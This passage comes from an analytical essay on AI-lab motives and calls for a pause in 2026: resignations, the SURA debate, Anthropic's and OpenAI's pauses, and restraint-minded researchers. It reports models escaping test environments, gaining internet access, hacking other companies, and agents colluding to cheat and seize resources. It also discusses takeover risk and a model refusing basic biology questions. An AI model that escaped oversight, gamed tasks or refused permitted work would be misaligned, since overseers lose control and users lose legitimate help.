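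*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) counts two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan thought this support from key staff set the episode apart from earlier resignations. Hubinger's statement was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and presents itself as the careful AI company. He took some risk in making it, though far less than Coxon took by leaving.

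Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is serious, so something else must explain their different choices. Coxon thought competition would undermine even a well-meaning lab, while Hubinger thought his lab was doing its best. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger accepts the argument that a lab that stopped alone would let less careful developers take the lead. That is plausible, though in the quoted remarks Hubinger gives his opinion of Anthropic rather than his reason for working there.

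Coxon's and Hubinger's jobs may explain their choices as much as their opinions do. A pretraining researcher who resigns slows capabilities progress a little, at least until the company replaces him, whereas a company that loses its head of alignment science loses some of its ability to make its models safe. Someone who wanted only to reduce the risk of extinction could reasonably have quit Coxon's job and kept Hubinger's, so the two could have chosen differently while holding the same values and nearly the same beliefs.

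Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown within a week of Coxon's post. Amodei made his own call that month for much the same reasons as Coxon had given. Coxon feared that people were losing control of AI research and told Mills that the summer's cyber incidents had made the danger evident. But Amodei wanted companies to keep building, more slowly and under supervision, while Coxon no longer wanted to take part. Amodei later proposed letting the government block dangerous models, which would address part of Coxon's complaint that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

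### Should the careful people stop first?

In *Against SURA*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends people who stay at AI companies. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals race on, and that its employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety. They also think that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others.

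Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably not happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies build a lead over their rivals. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, work on making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Nobody would be left to carry this out if the careful companies had already shut down and the careful researchers had resigned.

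Supporting Plan C requires no interest in AI's benefits. A researcher who cared only about humanity's survival could still stay at Anthropic for Alexander's reasons. An alignment researcher's decision to stay is therefore poor evidence of techno-optimism or greed.

Irving gives the best answer to Alexander. He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the proposal and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving defends a pause that ends if nobody follows. A lab that tried it would lose some of its lead, but it would still exist, still have its safety researchers and have done more alignment work than it would have without the pause. Plan C would still be possible, and the world would have had a chance at Plan A.

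Irving also disputes the idea that a lab would find it easier to promise to stop on the condition that others do. To keep such a promise, executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind. A lab that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. The weakness of Irving's plan is that a lab only a few weeks ahead could lose first place before it learned whether anyone would follow, so the plan suits a lab with a comfortable lead much better than one in a close race.

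This answers Alexander about companies, but an employee who resigns cannot easily change her mind a month later. For individuals, a better reply is Mowshowitz's claim that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports him. After the post, public attention to AI risk surged, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon was not solely responsible, since OpenAI had published its own worrying posts the weekend before. Coxon's sacrifice made the warning credible, but Hubinger also helped by staying in a position that made it hard to dismiss the warning as the opinion of one disillusioned young man. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had resigned beforehand, no senior insider would have been left to confirm it.

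Writing as Vitalik (2026), Buterin makes a moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is in practice the same as crude nationalist racing, because in both cases people justify speeding up dangerous technology by saying that they are the good guys. He borrows a test from Alexander's earlier essays, which favoured methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical argument passes this test, but violence fails it, and so does racing, because any lab can tell itself that it is the careful one.

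Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces. He considers war evil, for example, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace responds with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a safety company switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

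Pace has found a flaw in the Ukrainian comparison. Ukraine's weapons do not threaten to kill every Ukrainian, while a careful lab's superintelligence might kill everyone. But in the story about Mexico, Pace asks what the government should do after it has stopped the cartels, whereas Alexander worries that nobody will stop the less careful developers. In Carlsmith's invented numbers, extinction has a 50 per cent chance if the careful side wins and a 60 per cent chance if the other side does. Alexander is thinking about the 10-point difference and Pace about the 50 per cent risk that remains even if the careful side wins, and both are right about the part they consider. A researcher who finds a 50 per cent risk intolerable, whoever causes it, has a reason to leave that Alexander does not address.

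### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The outside evaluators it promised in September have started work.

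Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week delay to one training run delays dangerous AI by two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods in December, and the training run can use them when it starts.

Lifland thinks more highly of the 14-day wait, although it sounds like a smaller step. The wait would apply to each new frontier model, so the delays would add up. Anthropic has only promised to try it, but if the company kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

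The pretraining delay is too short to show how Amodei weighs cures against safety. By the break-even formula used earlier, someone who counts only people alive today should accept a two-and-a-half-day delay if it cuts a 10 per cent risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Even a person desperate for cures would accept that delay if they thought the extra security work helped at all. A two-year delay would test his priorities, because he would have to accept that many people will die of diseases he hopes AI will cure.

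The commercial cost is harder to judge. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Fortune took the company's results from a securities filing:

| Third quarter of 2026 | |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47 per cent, down from about 144 per cent |
| Operating result | A loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter |
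| Net loss | $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes |
| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |

Customers keep paying for Anthropic's existing models when a training run starts late, so the delay does not cost the company the nearly $8 billion that six weeks of revenue comes to at this rate. The delay does risk leaving Anthropic with a weaker product than its rivals for some weeks next year. Pausing the release of new models probably costs more, since new models attract customers and Anthropic's growth had already slowed. A company that cared only about its share price would have had good reasons to avoid both steps just before going public.

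Anthropic might also have had business reasons for these steps. Amodei describes them as a demonstration of the company's belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and laws based on those principles would bind its competitors too. A reputation for care attracts recruits and cautious corporate customers. Delaying a training run may even free some computing power for paying customers, which would help a company that blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Amodei did not give this as a reason, and it would not explain the pause in releases. Together, the steps suggest that Anthropic's leaders will accept some commercial risk for safety before an accident forces them to.

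### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause was broader but shorter. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When frontier training resumed, it ran without live internet access. OpenAI also has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

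Fortune reports that earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, after models from both companies broke out of their test environments over the summer. In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The September pause delayed OpenAI's most valuable work by eleven days in the middle of a race, so its managers evidently took the incident seriously. But the incident makes their motives harder to infer. Even a lab that cared only about profit would want to know how its model had reached the internet before it resumed training, because another attack on outside companies could lead to lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic's delay slowed AI very little but is slightly better evidence of motive, because nothing had just gone wrong.

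OpenAI's pause weakens lab employees' common excuse that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. The company stopped alone for eleven days, kept its place among the leading labs and released stronger models within two months. This shows that a leading lab can manage a short pause, which is all that Irving's plan requires at the start, though it doesn't prove that a lab could manage a year-long one.

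### What would make a lab stop for good?

Labs have now paused particular training runs, evaluations and releases when something went wrong or a safeguard wasn't ready. But no frontier lab has announced that a condition for giving up the pursuit of superintelligence has been met. OpenAI never stepped aside for a rival under its Charter before it dropped the promise to do so. Anthropic has not declared that the world is in the pessimistic scenario described in *Core views*.

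Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said there was no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear progress towards one, and Anthropic went on building. It did not break its word, because Amodei promised to stop only if the company came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A lab could remain in this position without breaking such a promise until it trains a superintelligence. A better condition would require the lab to stop at a stated level of capability unless it could show that it knew how to continue safely.

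Spending commitments make such a promise harder to keep. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can afford to start one training run six weeks late, but if it stopped developing new models for good, its revenue would probably fall as rivals overtook it, and it would struggle to meet those commitments. A decision to stop would therefore be far better evidence of its leaders' sincerity than anything they have done so far. These commitments also give them a strong incentive never to conclude that they should stop.

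Some conduct would count against the motives these people profess. Anthropic has said it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so it would be damaging if the company loosened a safety threshold just as one of its models was about to fail it. It would also be damaging if Amodei, who has asked for a law that lets the government block dangerous models, lobbied to weaken the bill once it threatened an Anthropic release. Coxon would look less sincere if he took a job improving models at another lab once the attention faded, as would Hubinger if he kept quiet after the company overruled his team on something important.

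All these tests concern fear of the danger, as do the resignation, the delay and the pause, in which no one gave up anything for the sake of cures or an end to poverty. To show that they build AI for its benefits, a lab's leaders would have to give up profit to deliver those benefits. Amodei believes the market will deliver many of them anyway, which is a fair defence for treatments that rich patients will buy. It doesn't cover malaria or tuberculosis, which mostly kill people who can pay very little. A lab could provide the kind of evidence that is now missing by reserving a large share of its computing power for those diseases at a loss, when computing power is scarce and software companies will pay more for it.

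## How researchers who favour restraint explain their view

Some people who want AI held back object mainly because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If researchers proved they could make one do exactly what its developers intend, these people would be glad to see it built. They want much the same future as Amodei and Clune but see far more danger in getting there. Others would still object, either because they fear that even obedient AI would leave most people without a purpose or because they distrust the intentions of the people it would obey.

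### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares ever want superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who now leads it, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its thesis, quoted by The Decoder, is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Those conditions make the claim narrower than the title, which sounds like a case against ever building superintelligence.

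Someone who accepts this thesis can still want superintelligence once the techniques and the understanding are good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, but that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Amodei on the ultimate goal than to anyone who would rather live without such machines.

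Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good results. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals its developers did not want and to pursue them too effectively for people to resist, which would leave developers no chance to correct their mistake.

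They also doubt that anyone will fix the problem in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". That helps explain why he and Soares now campaign for a halt instead of relying on alignment research.

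In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien review the year after the book came out. They write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before any of them hacked other companies. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, argued with one another and chose leaders. These events support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence that everyone would die, because the damage was small. However, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect humanity to survive early failures but not later ones.

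Techno-optimists can reply that the techniques will change. Anthropic's founding argument was that researchers need frontier models to improve safety methods, so building AI also changes the conditions the thesis assumes. Amodei adds that today's models seem to pick up a range of human-like personalities instead of one narrow goal. Both points are good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Someone who moved from near-certainty to Irving's 50 per cent because of them would still have ample reason to want a halt.

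### Christiano's case for pausing now

Paul Christiano puts the odds of disaster lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but he thinks it could come very soon. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He previously led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2026, though he spoke as a private citizen.

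In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if labs do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as saying that going as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

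These figures are consistent. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, and superintelligence built in a hurry goes wrong half the time, then the risk of a takeover that year is half of one third, or about 17 per cent.

Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better ways to train and run models until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz adds that alignment would also have to be ready. Christiano worries that a lab may see its models going wrong halfway through an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does AI research, and would then want to stop. But if China could steal the weights or the methods, stopping would no longer keep the technology under control.

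The risk of theft is a serious problem for anyone who plans to pause later. Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on the leading developer being able to hold its position once it arrives. Amodei wants democracies to use some of their lead over China to build more carefully. Nobody can use a lead this way if a thief could quickly copy the leader's work, so Christiano argues that good security has to come first.

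Christiano does not think the labs have a reliable way to keep superintelligence under control. According to Patel, he expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of succeeding. Like many people at the labs, he hopes AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion, but he still wants the labs to pause first.

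A techno-optimist could answer that labs can improve security while research continues, as Anthropic says it is doing during its six-week delay. A pause on ideas would also be hard to check, since researchers can come up with ideas anywhere, and computing power would keep growing during it, so progress might jump when the pause ended. The strength of this answer depends mostly on timing. Labs can do research and improve security at the same time if superintelligence is ten years away, but if there is a one-in-three chance of it within a year, they could easily still be fixing their security when it arrives.

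Christiano's pause would end once its conditions were met, so someone could support it and still want superintelligence built. But his opening assessment in the interview was entirely about the danger, so we can't tell from it whether he wants superintelligence for its benefits or simply expects somebody to build it.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the odds of an explosion

Later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, and Lifland wrote in the project's reply to Amodei that it wants a pause as soon as possible. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. When Patel interviewed him earlier, he thought AGI was three decades away and was leaving the research group Epoch AI to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He doesn't oppose powerful AI, though he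 isn't known as a safety researcher.

They disagree most about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems keep finding ways to get more out of them. Better AI makes the research more efficient, which produces better AI, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

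| Who | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if labs do not slow down | About one in three |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10 per cent than to 1 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion within about three years | Over 50 per cent |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion within about three years | 10 to 20 per cent |

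When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control, and misaligned AIs will be running the world. His prediction depends on a choice people can still make, and losing control need not mean that everyone dies.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. On his figures, there is at least an 80 per cent chance that no explosion comes in the next three years. If governments could sustain only one pause of a year or two, starting it now would probably mean it ended before the dangerous period began. His median date for full automation is 2040. The episode's subtitle gives another argument about timing: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause might not last if it began before the public saw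 the danger.

Waiting is risky because the warning could come too late. If Kokotajlo is right and AI automates its own research in 2027, the clearest evidence might appear with only months left to act. Even Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion means a 5 to 10 per cent chance of disaster within three years if, as Christiano apparently thinks, an explosion would end badly half the time.

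Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence. On this point Amodei, who wants to deny China advanced chips, is further from Kokotajlo than Erdil is.

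### Descendants or invaders?

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether superintelligent AIs would be like descendants or invaders. Patel describes the issue as how well we should expect future AIs to treat us when they are far more numerous and intelligent than people, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice.

The comparison with descendants is appealing because most people accept that their grandchildren will run the world, hold different values and perhaps think some of their grandparents' customs barbaric, and don't regard this as a catastrophe. If AIs grew out of human culture and cared about us, losing control to them might be more like growing old than being conquered. That would be the strongest form of the techno-optimist case, since even a failure of control could turn out well.

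But grandchildren number in the billions and their faults partly cancel out, whereas a small flaw in one AI model's character would appear in all of its copies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. In effect, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He said nobody currently chooses those minds' values, because nobody knows how to specify them.

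Current models' good behaviour is encouraging, but people can still correct these models and switch them off. We do not know whether the good behaviour would last once people could no longer do so. That is mostly a causal question, but there is also a question of principle. Someone could be confident that AIs would flourish and treat the last humans kindly, and still think a world without human descendants would be a terrible loss.

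### A professor who would rather wait for a cure

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has an unusually strong personal reason to want AI soon. At 20, she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she wrote that surgeons had just removed her ovaries at 35. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and one in four carriers of Pierson's mutation develops it by 40, which is double the average woman's lifetime risk.

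Her mentor was Amodei, whom she met when both hoped to use AI to detect cancer. He advised her on how to enter the field and helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate. Yet she found herself hoping that OpenAI's next major model would disappoint.

One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI progresses fastest in settings such as chess, where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely. Data on cancer are limited and come from slow biological experiments and clinical trials, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks scientists haven't yet made full use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, for example, hasn't yet revolutionised drug development.

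Her other reason is that more powerful AI models would have effects beyond curing cancer. If that were all they did, she writes, "I would cheer for their arrival." Her example is Anthropic's model Fable 5, which arrived before society was ready for it and did little for patients. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether.

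Despite the title of her essay, Pierson values the cure as much as any techno-optimist does, and much of her disagreement with Amodei is about how quickly AI could deliver it. Because she doubts that AI will deliver it soon, she also gives up less by waiting. Her essay still deserves weight because she is arguing against her own interests. In the break-even example, someone with a high risk of dying soon needs a larger gain in safety to make waiting worthwhile.

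Techno-optimists can reply that Pierson may accept this risk for herself but cannot accept it for other patients. Many cancers have no preventive surgery, and someone with a year to live might choose differently. Amodei acknowledged the slow experiments and poor data she describes, and still hoped for rapid progress against cancer. But three months after her essay appeared, he too called for companies to slow down.

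Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, also questions the promise that AI will cure disease. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he discusses what accelerationists call the invisible graveyard, the people whom faster progress could have saved. He accepts that if AI really could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would in effect be letting people die, but he asks whether it can. Amodei lost his father to a disease that later became curable, so losing a parent to illness evidently doesn't determine how fast someone wants AI to arrive.

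### What a cure would leave unsolved

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, leaves open whether AI will cure cancer. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that a cure would not address people's greatest fear, that machines will make them unnecessary.

Teslo draws her evidence from opinion polls. Americans now seem more hostile to building data centres than to nuclear power plants. They complain about water and electricity, but she suspects these practical objections express a vaguer fear. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. When pollsters ask how the government should respond, people overwhelmingly prefer well-paid jobs to direct payments. Teslo concludes that they value work for status, belonging and a sense of control as well as wages.

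Teslo thinks technology leaders talk about cancer because society still has a clear moral language for health and the relief of suffering, but has become much less confident talking about dignity or purpose. She considers curing disease a very noble mission, but not worth it if most people's lives become permanently less important as a result.

Solving alignment would not satisfy her. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still take over nearly everyone's work, perhaps sooner because companies would trust it. Her values differ from those of Clune, who starts with people dying of disease and treats their survival as the most urgent thing at stake.

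The polls don't fully support her argument. People who prefer jobs to government payments are choosing between two ways of coping with AI. Nobody asked them whether they would give up a cure for leukaemia to keep their jobs, and a parent with a sick child would probably choose the cure.

Amodei answered more directly in *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that people find meaning mostly in relationships and that an activity doesn't become pointless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, but they still enjoy playing football or making music. This argument is persuasive about hobbies but less so about power. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments need their taxes, and they would lose that influence if the economy no longer needed them. Amodei would have to show how they could keep a say in their own future.

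### Utilitarians and a universe of happy AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for its sake.

Hendrycks argues that total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and do not care which species enjoys it. AIs might one day be conscious and much better than people at turning energy into happiness. If so, he argues, a consistent utilitarian would want AIs to have nearly all the resources, even if that left humans with almost none. He cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss giving such AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. He does not think people could rely on keeping even that small share, because no one can control outcomes so precisely.

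Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should put safety above speed because extinction would forfeit all future wellbeing. Hendrycks has found a gap in this argument, since most of that wellbeing might still exist if happy AIs replaced humanity. On the earlier break-even figures, people who count future generations need a safety gain of 0.09 percentage points to justify a year's delay. If they thought a future with happy AIs in place of humans would be 90 per cent as good as one in which humans survived, they would need a gain of about 1 percentage point.

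But few utilitarians could be confident of that 90 per cent. An AI that seized power might suffer, or it might have no feelings at all, in which case a galaxy full of its copies would contain no happiness. A utilitarian who took these possibilities seriously would have a strong reason to reject the gamble and keep humans in charge until we understood far more about AI minds.

Hendrycks has little evidence about actual lab staff. He relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive. These are one person's impressions, not a survey of lab employees. Hendrycks also lists personal connections between Anthropic's leaders and founders of effective altruism, including a shared house and a marriage. These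 ties may indicate whose ideas the leaders have heard, but they are not evidence of what the leaders would do to humanity.

Hendrycks quotes no current employee of a frontier lab who would accept extinction in exchange for happy AIs. The people he quotes on handing power to AIs for moral reasons are mostly philosophers and researchers at other organisations. One of them, Tom Davidson of Forethought, was comparing control by AIs with rule by a single human, as Hendrycks points out. Hendrycks suggests that accelerationists at the labs keep their views quiet, but he says utilitarians can discuss theirs openly without controversy. If utilitarians can speak that openly, an investigation of their beliefs should be able to find one who says they would accept that trade.

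Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he still claims that they might accept some risk of it to avoid losing an enormously valuable future. This claim is harder to dismiss, because everyone who builds frontier AI accepts some risk. But they may accept it to cure human diseases or because they fear a rival, and his essay doesn't separate these motives. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more careful claim that scientists and chief executives have called human extinction acceptable "in a few cases". Its examples are Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

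*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls the essay well informed and says that effective altruists must be ready to answer its criticism of their movement. The obvious answer is that the movement has spent years trying to prevent human extinction. Hendrycks would reply that some effective altruists were protecting intelligent life in general, which could survive without humans. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask them whether they would still oppose an AI takeover if they knew the AIs would be happy.

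Hendrycks suggests that the government might eventually block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" inside AI companies. That would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy, which should worry anyone who shares his fear of a small group imposing its values on everyone else. Rules about what any lab may build would protect humanity from both reckless utilitarians and profit-seekers, without anyone having to tell them apart.

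Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that in November Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold. Under his proposal, labs could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. The exceptions suggest that he wants medical progress too, and expects specialised tools to provide much of it.

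Hendrycks added that most frontier labs have very few staff working on healthcare, because coding earns them money. He made an exception for Google, but said some of the others had one person on it or nobody. If he is right, this weakens the claim of lab leaders who give cures as their main reason for building AI. They could answer that a general-purpose model helps doctors and biologists whether or not the lab has a healthcare team, and that revenue from coding funds the research. But a company whose main goal was cures would probably still have more than one person working on them.

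Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The largest training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors can find without watching everybody. His objection would be much stronger if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

### How the two camps' values compare

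The table gives each side's usual answers to four questions of principle. Some people give a techno-optimist answer to one question and a restraint-minded answer to another.

| Question | Techno-optimists | Restraint-minded researchers | Common ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose interests count? | Everyone's, with emphasis on people who are sick or poor now | Everyone's; some put humans ahead of AIs or stress agency and purpose | Humanity's survival matters enormously |
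| What risk may builders impose? | A very small one, or one smaller than rivals would impose | None on this scale without strong evidence of safety and public consent | Companies should not decide alone |
| How much do benefits to the living weigh? | Enough to make long delays very costly | Enough to build AI eventually, or to build narrow medical tools now | Cures are worth having |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Often those who want to stop | Those who want to build | Labs should demonstrate safeguards before going further |

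The two camps disagree least about whose interests count. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to have superintelligence one day, and Pierson wants the same cure as Amodei. The sharper disagreements are over whether AIs matter as much as people and whether a long life is worth much without a purpose, and these could divide either camp. For example, a utilitarian who feared that AIs would suffer might want a longer pause than Hendrycks does.

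Amodei and Lifland both want to make the danger very small and disagree mainly about how long that would take. Techno-optimists and restraint-minded researchers differ in principle over what to do if the danger cannot be made small in time. A techno-optimist may then accept a large risk because a rival would impose a larger one. Many restraint-minded researchers think no company has the right to take such a risk with everyone's lives, whatever its rivals do. Coxon suggested as much when he resigned.

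Restraint also imposes risks on people who did not agree to them. Patients may die waiting for treatments, and enforcement could lead to conflict. The Decoder notes that Yudkowsky's proposals have included military strikes on rogue data centres. He can defend such strikes if he is right that the alternative is everyone's death, but people who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent would also live under the threat of war. Consent is therefore a problem for both camps, although a pause, unlike extinction, is reversible.

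People on both sides say they value the lives that AI might save, but they draw different conclusions. wolajacy reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Everyone now alive will die if ageing continues, but the reversal treats a death at 85 and the end of humanity as the same kind of loss. Someone who cares about people alive today can reject that comparison, because most people also want their children to outlive them.

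The question of who bears the burden of proof may have the largest practical effect, since nobody can currently show that superintelligence would be safe or that it could never be. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That standard lets Anthropic continue while the question is open, whereas the Future of Life Institute's letter would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Katja Grace supports the stricter rule because she thinks stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much.

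The camps moved closer on this point in late 2026. Amodei asked for a law under which the government could block dangerous models, and Altman and Brockman proposed that labs demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Both proposals would put more of the burden of proof on the companies, though none of the three has said how strong the proof must be.

AI safety researchers remain divided over whether anyone can stop the race to build advanced AI. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that lab chief executives are desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them. He said they would like something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that is possible. Krueger shares their fear. A chief executive who came to think an agreement could work might support one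 without caring any less about curing disease.
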